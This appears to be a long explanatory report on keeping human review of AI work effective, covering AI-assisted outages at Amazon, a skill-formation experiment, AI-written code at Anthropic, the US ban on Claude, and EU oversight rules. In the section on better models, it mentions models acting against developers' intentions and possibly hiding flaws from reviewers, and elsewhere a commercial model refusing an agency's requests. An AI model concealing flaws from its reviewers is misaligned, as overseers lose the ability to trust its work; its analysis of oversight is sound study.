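In the one incident that Amazon connects with AI, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the real cause was that its systems let an engineer's mistake have too wide an effect.

The two sides may disagree partly because they are describing different things. The briefing note covered several months, while Amazon's statement covered outages over about a week. The wiki incident could also count as an AI-assisted change without involving any AI-written code. But the two sides directly contradict each other on the sign-off rule, and no public document settles it. Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, reports that someone deleted the reference to AI from the note before the meeting. That could mean Amazon was hiding an embarrassing finding or correcting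 a mistaken one.

There is better evidence that Amazon tightened its checks in some way. CNBC, which obtained internal documents, reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. This does not necessarily contradict Amazon's denial, because the extra scrutiny could apply to everyone, not just engineers who use AI. It is unclear exactly what the friction consisted of or how long it lasted.

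It is also unclear whether AI made outages more common. Amazon's statement gives a specific cause for only one of them. A full list of causes would not be enough either, because if half of all changes were AI-assisted, about half of the incidents would involve AI even if it added no risk. An outsider would need to know how often changes with and without AI led to incidents, preferably for similar kinds of change. Amazon also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. Losing people who knew the systems could have made outages more likely or slower to fix, but nobody has shown that it did.

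Other companies can learn the most from the wiki incident, which is also the one Amazon admits. Testing the code would not have caught the problem, because the fault was in advice that an engineer chose to follow. The engineer needed either to know the system well enough to doubt the advice or to ask someone who did.

### What programmers learn when AI writes the code

Engineers usually get that kind of knowledge by writing and repairing code themselves. Shen and Tamkin ran a randomised experiment for Anthropic to test what happens when AI does part of that work. As Anthropic describes it, they recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year. None of them knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several jobs at once. After a warm-up, the engineers used Trio to build two features and then took a quiz. They knew the quiz was coming,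 but the researchers encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

All the participants could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that those with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) gives the difference as 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen engineer from the group without AI would outscore one from the AI group about 70% of the time. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, so on this task they learned less with no clear benefit in return.

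The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code. This is worrying because reviewers have to find errors in the code they review.

The experiment does not show that programmers lose skill over the long term. None of the participants knew Trio beforehand, so it tested learning and bears more on never-skilling than on skill erosion. It also covered only one task, with a quiz straight afterwards. An engineer who uses Trio again the following week may pick up what they missed, or the gap may widen as they accumulate libraries they only half understand. Encouraging participants to hurry probably made them rely on the assistant more than they would if they wanted to learn. Those who handed the work over to the AI scored lowest, but they chose to work that way, so they may have differed from the others to begin with.

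To measure long-term skill loss, researchers would need repeated tests without AI and a comparison group of engineers who still write code by hand. Such engineers are becoming hard to find, as over 70% of developers in a 2026 survey cited by He and colleagues used AI every day. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that current data cannot show whether AI is eroding skill formation across the population. Usage records show what people produce with AI but not what they could do without it, and controlled studies are small. Fan proposes linking the two by giving independent tests to people who agree to share their usage records, while varying whether the AI supplies answers, hints or feedback.

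This uncertainty matters most for beginners. Today's reviewers learned to judge code by writing a lot of it. One senior engineer at Anthropic said they mostly use AI when they already know what the answer should look like, which they learned by doing software engineering "the hard way". If companies hire fewer juniors, or have them mainly pass AI's code along, there may be too few capable reviewers in ten years. Rinta-Kahila, who studied AccComp, told Lenharo that the next generation of programmers may not understand the foundations of coding well.

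Company announcements provide little evidence on whether AI is causing companies to hire fewer juniors. In June 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that efficiency gains from AI would reduce the company's workforce, but he later attributed the October job cuts to culture. Those cuts fell mostly on middle managers rather than juniors. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by a similar proportion for junior and senior engineers, which gave the company no clear reason to prefer seniors. But output here means the number of changes submitted, which doesn't show whether juniors were learning to judge them. He and colleagues cite other research in which the ability to evaluate and debug AI's output remained concentrated among experienced developers.

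AI also raised output much less in the older parts of the company's code. Output rose by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by 12% in older ones, an increase that was not statistically significant. The company's core product dates from 2012, so for now it needs people who know the old code.

AI may improve some of the training that junior engineers get. Anthropic's engineers said that junior colleagues ask them questions less often because they ask Claude instead. One senior engineer found this sad but thought the juniors got better answers and learned faster. That is plausible for juniors who want to understand, since they can ask for as many explanations as they need at any time. But the experiment suggests that many people in a hurry won't use AI that way.

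### AI companies and their own models

AI companies have handed more of their programming to AI than most companies have, and the AI's code is checked by the same staff whose work it is taking over. Some of that code is used to build the next model, so a mistake they miss could affect more than one product.

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Its leaders have estimated 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

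Coding is also only part of research. Even so, Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, calculates from the extra code that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if the code is as good as it used to be. Kwa says that colleagues disagree with some of this, and that Claude has checked the mathematics but no other person has. The practice of having AI write code and people review it evidently isn't confined to AI companies.

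Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and one of its success stories shows why. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Reading all the fixes within the month would have meant reviewing nearly 40 every working day. Anthropic doesn't say how people checked them. Perhaps nobody had to read each one closely, because the engineers could see the errors disappear. But a drop in those errors wouldn't reveal a new fault that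 the fixes introduced somewhere else.

Many of Anthropic's staff are aware of the problem. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They used Claude for about 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it. Using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes the coding skills that may fade through using it. The report calls this the "paradox of supervision". One engineer worried less about losing the ability to work alone than about losing the ability to oversee the AI safely. Another, who works in security, recalled Claude proposing something "really smart in the dangerous way" that only an experienced person would have recognised as a problem.

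Some engineers protected their skills by occasionally doing a task themselves even when they knew Claude could handle it. Others were relaxed about losing skills. One admitted to losing software engineering skills but said they no longer needed them, and that the skills "could come back if they ever needed to". Another said that worrying about getting rusty assumes coding will one day go back to how it was, and didn't think it would.

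These are opinions, and nobody tested what the engineers could still do. Their own employer asked the questions, their answers were not anonymous, and people with strong views may have been more likely to respond. Much more capable models have also come out since the study. By 2026 one employee had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bainbridge described a similar problem among operators who step in suddenly without a feel for the state of the plant.

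Outsiders have trouble judging how well this supervision works. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. That may well be true, but without that evidence readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. Since September, Anthropic has proposed publishing regular figures on how well it oversees its agents, and it plans to give several outside organisations access to check them.

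*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main findings that AI capabilities were improving at about twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and that METR had observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that human review is a bottleneck, but both may be true, because a shortage of reviewers slows a company only if it insists on human review. The company that He and colleagues studied kept up its pace by letting work bypass its reviewers, and an AI company racing its competitors has at least as much reason to do the same.

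### Will better models cancel the debt?

The Anthropic engineers who are relaxed about losing skills have a serious argument. If models improve faster than people lose skill, the errors people can no longer catch will mostly stop happening, and the safety debt will never lead to harm.

Progress has been fast enough to make this plausible. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour.

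A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows roughly tenfold in a year. If a model is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of work, a horizon ten times as long means about a tenth as many errors on a short task. The effect of losing human review, by contrast, has a limit. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, five times as many get through when they catch none. The invented figures below start from a company where AI makes an error in 10% of changes.

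| Situation | Changes | AI error rate | Catch rate | Slip through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1,000 | 10% | 80% | 20 |
| A year later, without human checks | 1,000 | 1% | 0% | 10 |
| Three times as many changes, without human checks | 3,000 | 1% | 0% | 30 |
| As many changes, but a fifth of the original errors persist | 3,000 | 2.8% | 0% | 84 |
| The same errors, with today's human checks | 3,000 | 2.8% | 80% | 17 |

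The second row shows the strength of the argument, since the company has abolished human review and still lets through half as many errors as before. The third row adds the growth in output that He and colleagues observed, which pushes the total number of errors above where it started. In the fourth row, the AI has become ten times better at avoiding most errors but no better at avoiding the remaining fifth, which soon make up most of what gets through. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether all kinds of error become rarer together.

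It also depends on companies still giving AI the same tasks, but they give it harder ones as it improves. In the six months to August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input in Anthropic's coding sessions grew from about 10 to 21 on average, and the tasks became more complex. On the assumption above, a model with a 27-hour horizon would fail only about one in 40 one-hour tasks, but it fails half of 27-hour tasks. Because companies use some of each improvement to attempt harder work, the error rate doesn't fall as fast as the horizon grows.

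METR's tests suggest that as AI models improve, some kinds of error decline more slowly than others. Its latest update included tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article suggests this may be because developers train models largely by rewarding success, which is easy when a computer can check the answer and hard when success is vague or takes months to confirm. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also getting better at hard-to-score tasks, so the gap may be temporary.

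Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn in a session with Claude, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choices. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those of the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20% of the time. Models may be useful for catching an expert's mistakes well before they can replace the expert.

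Some people also doubt that the time horizons apply to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's results with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap was also widening, because the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolated between June and October 2026. This is more damaging to the argument than the gap's size, which would not defeat it alone because a factor of 33 is only about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's rate.

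Even if models keep improving, people will probably have to catch some kinds of failure for longer than others. A model may do the wrong job perfectly because nobody explained what they wanted. It may rely on an outdated document, as happened with a wiki at Amazon. A better model might detect that the wiki was old, but it can't take account of a change that nobody wrote down. A model may also have permission to delete something it shouldn't, but companies can deal with that by restricting access, without many skilled reviewers. Recognising an outdated fact or a misunderstood goal usually takes someone who knows the system and its purpose.

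People can let other skills go, as programmers have done before. Some of Anthropic's staff compared AI with programming languages that handle low-level work such as managing memory, so that most programmers no longer learn to do it themselves. One of them added that most engineers had lost a deep understanding of memory, and few companies seem to have suffered much for it. But a programming language follows exact rules, and engineers have used vast amounts of code to test the tools that translate it into machine instructions. A request in English can have several reasonable interpretations, so someone has to notice if the AI picks the wrong one.

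More capable models could also make some mistakes harder to find. Anthropic says today's models are occasionally misaligned, meaning they act against their developers' intentions, and that this could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors. It describes this as one possibility among several, and also considers that models might solve such problems better than people could. If a model hides a flaw from its reviewers or fails to detect it, asking a similar model to check the work may not help.

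The argument that better AI cancels the debt is therefore convincing for faults that automated tests can detect, and a company may reasonably stop having people look for those. It is much less convincing for other faults, and a company's revert rate doesn't show how many of them it has. The argument also assumes that the company will always have the better model. The engineer who expects old skills to come back if needed may be right, but AccComp's accountants were still relearning theirs about two years after the firm switched off its software.

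## Going back: barred suppliers, retired models and rehired staff

An organisation that loses an AI system can switch to another model or have people do the work again. Switching is mostly a technical job, but returning to human work requires enough people who still know how to do it. The accounting firm AccComp had no equivalent software to move to, so its staff had to relearn the work.

In 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude, and several of them switched to rival models. The year before, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the payments company Klarna each decided they needed more customer service staff than they had planned for.

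### How a process comes to fit one model

Suppose the benefits office has used the same AI for two years. Staff have added reminders to its instructions, such as "Do not treat a fortnightly payslip as a monthly one." They have set a confidence score below which drafts go to a caseworker, and the caseworkers have learned which mistakes to look for. These adjustments all fit one model's errors, and a different model will make different ones. Scientific American raises the same problem for military staff who had spent months getting used to Claude.

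A model may also refuse work that another version would accept. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude instead of the one adapted for government, and the commercial version refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

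In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described the general problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. When a team has a model that almost does what it needs, the quickest solution is to leave that model alone and add a second one that learns to correct its output. Other teams may then add corrections to the correction, creating a "correction cascade". Each layer depends on the errors of the one below, so improving any single layer can make the whole system worse.

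A simple correction in the benefits office could cause the same trouble. Suppose the AI reads applicants' monthly income from their payslips, and its figure is always $100 too low because it leaves out an allowance. The office adds $100 to every reading. Then the supplier ships a better model, whose readings are only $10 too low. The office keeps adding $100, so its records, which were correct with the old model, are now $90 too high. It records an applicant who earns $2,000 as earning $2,090.

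Sculley and colleagues also warn about "undeclared consumers", other systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. Perhaps the office's fraud team has a spreadsheet that takes the AI's uncorrected income figures from a log file. The team has noticed that for honest applicants, the AI's figure is $100 below the income they declared, so it investigates anyone whose gap is less than $50, since they probably earn more than they said. With the new model, the gap for an honest applicant is only $10, so the spreadsheet flags every honest applicant. The manager who approved the new model did not know that the fraud team used the AI's figures.

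A better model can also weaken the human check. In the invented figures below, the office handles 10,000 cases and sends caseworkers only the drafts that fall below a confidence threshold. Caseworkers correct 90% of the errors they see. The new model makes fewer errors but gives them higher confidence scores, so the same threshold flags only 30% of them, compared with 90% of the old model's errors.

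| | Wrong drafts | Sent to a caseworker | Corrected | Slip through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 500 | 450 | 405 | 95 |
| New model, old threshold | 300 | 90 | 81 | 219 |
| New model, new threshold | 300 | 270 | 243 | 57 |

The new model makes 40% fewer errors, but more than twice as many get through until the office changes the threshold. Changing it takes seconds, but the office first has to realise that there is a problem, and it needs a set of cases with known answers to choose the right number. It could easily miss the problem, because its records would show caseworkers making 81 corrections instead of 405, which looks like an improvement.

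Sculley and colleagues suggest that a team restrict access to a model's output, so that nobody uses it without the team's knowledge. They also suggest keeping a frozen copy of anything the system depends on until the team has tested the new version, although the copy gradually goes out of date. A third precaution is to put a standard interface around the model, so that the rest of the system doesn't depend on its quirks. This matters because the model is often a small part of the system. They estimate that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data in and out of the model.

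That estimate is illustrative rather than measured, and it concerns an older kind of system. An office that rents a language model may need much less glue code, but it has less control over the frozen copy, because the supplier decides how long to keep offering it.

### The US government's ban on Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. It was the first model of its kind on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to let the model be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

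On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it, even activity unrelated to defence. Anthropic sued in two courts. The dates below come from the California court's order and the case history in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

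| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal designation |
| 5 March | The Pentagon tells its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 26 March | A federal court in California suspends the ban |
| 8 April | A federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend a parallel designation under another law |
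| 27 August | The California court rules the ban unlawful |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the parallel designation |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had violated the constitutional right to free speech by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising its views. Her order leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The appeals court held, by 2–1, that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

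When the first two rulings diverged in April, MeriTalk reported that civilian agencies could keep working with Anthropic, but the Pentagon could exclude it. Defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work. The final rulings left that division in place. The government was expected to appeal against the California decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). By 20 November, the appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the other case, but Morse (2026) predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would.

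### What agencies replaced, and what they did meanwhile

Some civilian agencies switched models within days. The State Department moved its internal chatbot, StateChat, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to an internal document reported in Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). Staff who had built their own tools on Claude had until 6 March, a week after Trump's order, to move them to another approved model. GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024 and Claude's in June 2025, so StateChat lost 13 months of knowledge about the world.

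Other agencies had to find out what they depended on. On 2 March, three days after Trump's order, the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". According to TechRadar, the department urged them to use ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. The pause may have been only a legal precaution, but it also meant that no other model or person took over the work for a time.

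The Pentagon had a harder job. Before the ban, a senior official told Axios that disentangling Claude would be "an enormous pain". Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month even to begin replacing the Anthropic products used for operations in Iran. Capacity reported that users inside the department expected the whole process to take up to 18 months. They blamed rebuilding connections to other software and retesting the altered systems more than buying a replacement.

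Meanwhile the military kept using Claude. It was part of Maven, a Palantir system that sorts intelligence and helps select targets, and McNamee cites Washington Post sources who said Claude would stay there until a replacement was ready. The California court accepted Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Most businesses reach a model over the internet, so their supplier could cut them off overnight.

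In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that Maven had done so "months ago". By 5 October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to a BBC report cited in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). It finished about a month later than planned because so many systems contained Claude. The move took seven months, while some users had feared it would take 18.

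It is hard to tell how well the replacements work. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. But he led the negotiations with Anthropic and wrote the memo that justified the ban, so he has an interest in calling the move a success. In March, Pentagon staff and contractors had described Claude as superior to the alternatives. Air Force Times (2026) reported that some were delaying the change and others were preparing to switch back once the dispute ended.

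One official told Vincent that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. But the official mainly blamed the Pentagon's AI platform, which could not run agents or connect to an email inbox, and a better model would not fix those problems.

These accounts are few and mostly anonymous, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published error rates from before and after the change. There is also no sign that intelligence analysts went back to sorting material by hand. The ban therefore tested how quickly a very large organisation could change suppliers, with months of notice and the old model still running, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the staff could have managed without AI.

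### Are models easy to swap?

In some ways, language models are much easier to replace than older business software. They take instructions and answer in ordinary language, so one model can interpret most of what an office has written for another. Several companies sell models of similar ability. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* notes that OpenAI announced a deal for the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of the ban.

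People also seem to adapt. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in its ChatGPT app without warning. So many users complained that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. But when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from the app in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Developers who build products on OpenAI's models usually get more notice, such as the three months they were given in April 2025 before losing GPT-4.5. They also have more to change, including thresholds and correction steps that people chatting in an app don't have.

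AI can help with the move too. A coding agent could search the benefits office's files for everything that uses the old model, and might find the fraud team's spreadsheet. It could rewrite the instructions, then run both models on thousands of old cases overnight and list every disagreement. This could cut weeks of work to a day or two. But somebody still has to decide which model is right when they disagree. If the office treats the old model's answers as correct, it will count the new model's corrections as errors.

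Leftover parts of an old system can also be dangerous. Sculley and colleagues mention Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. An office that changes models has to connect the new model and also find and remove the corrections it made for the old one.

A ban on a model can also cause problems for work already done with it. Taft, a law firm, warned contractors that they might have to disclose or undo their use of Claude in software built for the Pentagon. In a brief to the California court, trade associations complained that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Anthropic's help. Although an AI can rewrite a program quickly, contractors still need to know whether the law requires them to rewrite it.

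The Pentagon is responding to lock-in by using several suppliers. Michael said relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the quarrel with Anthropic, because any supplier might fall behind its rivals. Having several suppliers would also help in an outage, which comes without notice. On 10 June 2025 a routine update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from their network and disrupted its services for hours. A customer that had already tested a second model could have switched quickly. But if a large supplier's customers all switched to the same few rivals during an outage, they could overload those rivals, much as the San Francisco blackout overloaded Waymo's remote helpers.

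Using several suppliers makes it easier to leave any one of them, but does nothing to preserve human skill. It may even lower the catch rate for a while, because caseworkers who have learned one model's typical mistakes have to learn the next model's. If all the available models share a weakness, changing supplier won't help the office avoid it.

Organisations that get a few months' notice seem less likely to be trapped with one AI supplier than is commonly feared, but dependence on AI in general is harder to escape. Suppose a caseworker at a benefits office needs ten minutes to check an AI draft and 40 minutes to handle a case from scratch. If the office has cut its staff to match the lighter work, it will need four times as many caseworkers to do without AI, and it can't hire them as quickly as it could switch suppliers.

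### Commonwealth Bank and Klarna

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying calls were rising and the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones.

In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It said its assessment that the jobs were unnecessary "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The affected workers could keep their jobs, move to another role or leave.

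Even by the bank's own figure, the fall in calls it advertised was apparently too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. A reduction of 2,000 calls a week is about 44 per job, or nine per working day, and most call-centre workers answer far more than that. The bank may have expected further reductions, or the 45 people may have had other duties.

This mistake was easy to correct because the bank changed its mind within about a month. Its workers had no time to lose their skills, and it did not have to recruit and train strangers. If it had waited two years, many of them would have found other jobs. The union also gave the bank a reason to reconsider, which AccComp's managers lacked until clients and the tax agency complained. In the same month as the reversal, the bank announced a partnership with OpenAI, so it was not giving up on AI.

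Klarna went further with automation and took longer to reconsider. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats. It said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers got their problems solved in under two minutes instead of 11, were as satisfied as before, and came back with the same problem 25% less often.

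In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had fallen as a result. Klarna began a trial in which people worked remotely and chose their own hours, as Uber drivers do. Siemiatkowski wanted customers to always be able to reach a person.

Klarna's early figures did not show this. Average satisfaction can hold steady if the AI handles many easy questions well and a few difficult ones badly. A customer who gives up may also look like one who doesn't need to come back. Either could explain the gap between the figures and Siemiatkowski's later verdict, but Klarna did not publish enough detail to show whether quality had fallen all along or only for certain kinds of problem.

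Klarna's return to human customer service was smaller than headlines suggested. The trial began with only a couple of workers. Klarna added people for the customers the AI served badly, while giving the AI more of the work overall. In November 2025 the company said its assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, up from 700, and had saved it $60 million.

Neither company switched its AI off, so neither case shows what a full return to human work would require. By its own figure, Klarna would have to find and train the equivalent of 853 agents, and a trial with a handful of remote workers would do little to prepare it for that. If Klarna lost its current model, it would almost certainly look for another before going back to human agents.

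## Keeping human checks effective: legal duties and practical tests

An organisation that keeps its AI needs people who can still catch the AI's errors. From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of systems that could do serious harm. The Act lists what overseers should be able to do but leaves organisations to find out whether their staff can do it. Several methods could help, though each has drawbacks.

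### What Article 14 requires

Under the Act, a system is "high-risk" if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its use appears on a list. The list includes helping public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits, so the rules would probably apply to the invented benefits office if it were in the EU.

Article 14 mainly requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely and "remain aware" of automation bias.

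An extra rule for systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, which could exempt some of the uses where a false match does the most harm. Even where the rule applies, both checkers can make the same mistake, as two radiologists can.

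The benefits office would be a "deployer", an organisation that uses a system, and deployers have their own duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

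A lot depends on what counts as "necessary" support. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or requires anyone to measure one. A supplier might try to meet the automation bias requirement with an on-screen warning, though people can know about a bias and still have it. Article 14 also provides for a stop button, but neither article requires a check that the office could keep working after someone pressed it.

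### When the duties apply

The EU had planned to apply these duties to the listed uses from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

| System | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| On the list of high-risk uses | From 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product | From 2 August 2028 |
| Already in use by then, private sector | Only if its design changes significantly |
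| Already in use by then, for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A company that installs a hiring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never have to comply. That gives employers a reason to buy early and leave the design unchanged. The benefits office would have until 2030, unless its supplier changed the design significantly before then. It isn't obvious whether swapping one language model for another would count as a significant change.

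The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows the official European standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Nobody yet knows exactly how an inspector would decide whether a human check is effective.

The July regulation also weakened a more general duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it, but now have to take measures to help them develop that understanding.

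### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are unable to do the oversight the policies require. The rules then make faulty systems look safe. An agency can adopt an algorithm it would otherwise struggle to defend, because it can say that a person reviews every decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the reviewer, much as only the operator faced criminal charges after Uber's crash.

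Green has since raised the more mundane problem that overseers are often in a hurry. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) summarises comments to the Financial Times about the people who review decisions to ban Gmail accounts. These reviewers have many cases and little time, and may not be good at judging such decisions anyway.

The EU relies on human review, and *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes it as quickly becoming the default safeguard in US government too, in both the White House's policy framework and new state laws.

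The best reply to Green is that time, training and authority cost money, and organisations often supply them only when they have to. Uber, for example, removed the second person from its test cars when no rule required one. Under Article 26, a caseworker told to approve 100 drafts a day could argue that the office was not providing the support the law requires, and an inspector could ask for training records.

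*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, points out that regulators already refuse to accept token human review under the EU's data protection law. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the machine and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data. But the article expresses doubt that legislation can solve the whole problem, because a law that guarantees reviewers the chance to intervene cannot ensure that they can still tell when intervention is needed.

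Green is right that a duty to have an overseer is worth little if nobody checks whether the overseer catches anything. But that is a reason to make the duty more demanding, as Green proposes. Agencies would have to produce evidence that their human oversight works, and win public approval, before adopting an algorithm. The EU could achieve part of this without a new law if the missing standards required organisations to measure their overseers' catch rate.

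### Paying people to check AI that is nearly always right

Even a well-trained reviewer with enough time needs a reason to check. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that providing that reason becomes more expensive as AI improves, a problem they call the "human-AI contracting paradox". The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summarises it in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

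In a simplified version, checking a case costs the reviewer effort worth *c*, and the reviewer earns a bonus *b* for each error found. If the AI gets a share *p* of cases wrong and checking always reveals the error, checking a case earns *p × b* on average. It is worth the effort only if:

**b ≥ c ÷ p**

Suppose the effort is worth €1 per case. The bonus then has to be at least €20 when the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and at least €200 when it is wrong in 0.5%.

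Paying ten times as much for each error found does not necessarily raise the total bill tenfold, because reviewers find only a tenth as many errors. The cost rises far more if the office pays for correct decisions instead. With an error rate of 0.5%, a reviewer who checks nothing loses the payment in only one of every 200 cases. The payment therefore has to be €200 to make checking worthwhile, and the office has to pay it on nearly every case.

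| | AI wrong in 5% of cases | AI wrong in 0.5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus needed per error found | €20 | €200 |
| Average cost per case | €1 | €1 |
| Payment needed per correct decision | €20 | €200 |
| Average cost per case | About €20 | About €200 |

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of getting people to keep checking grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

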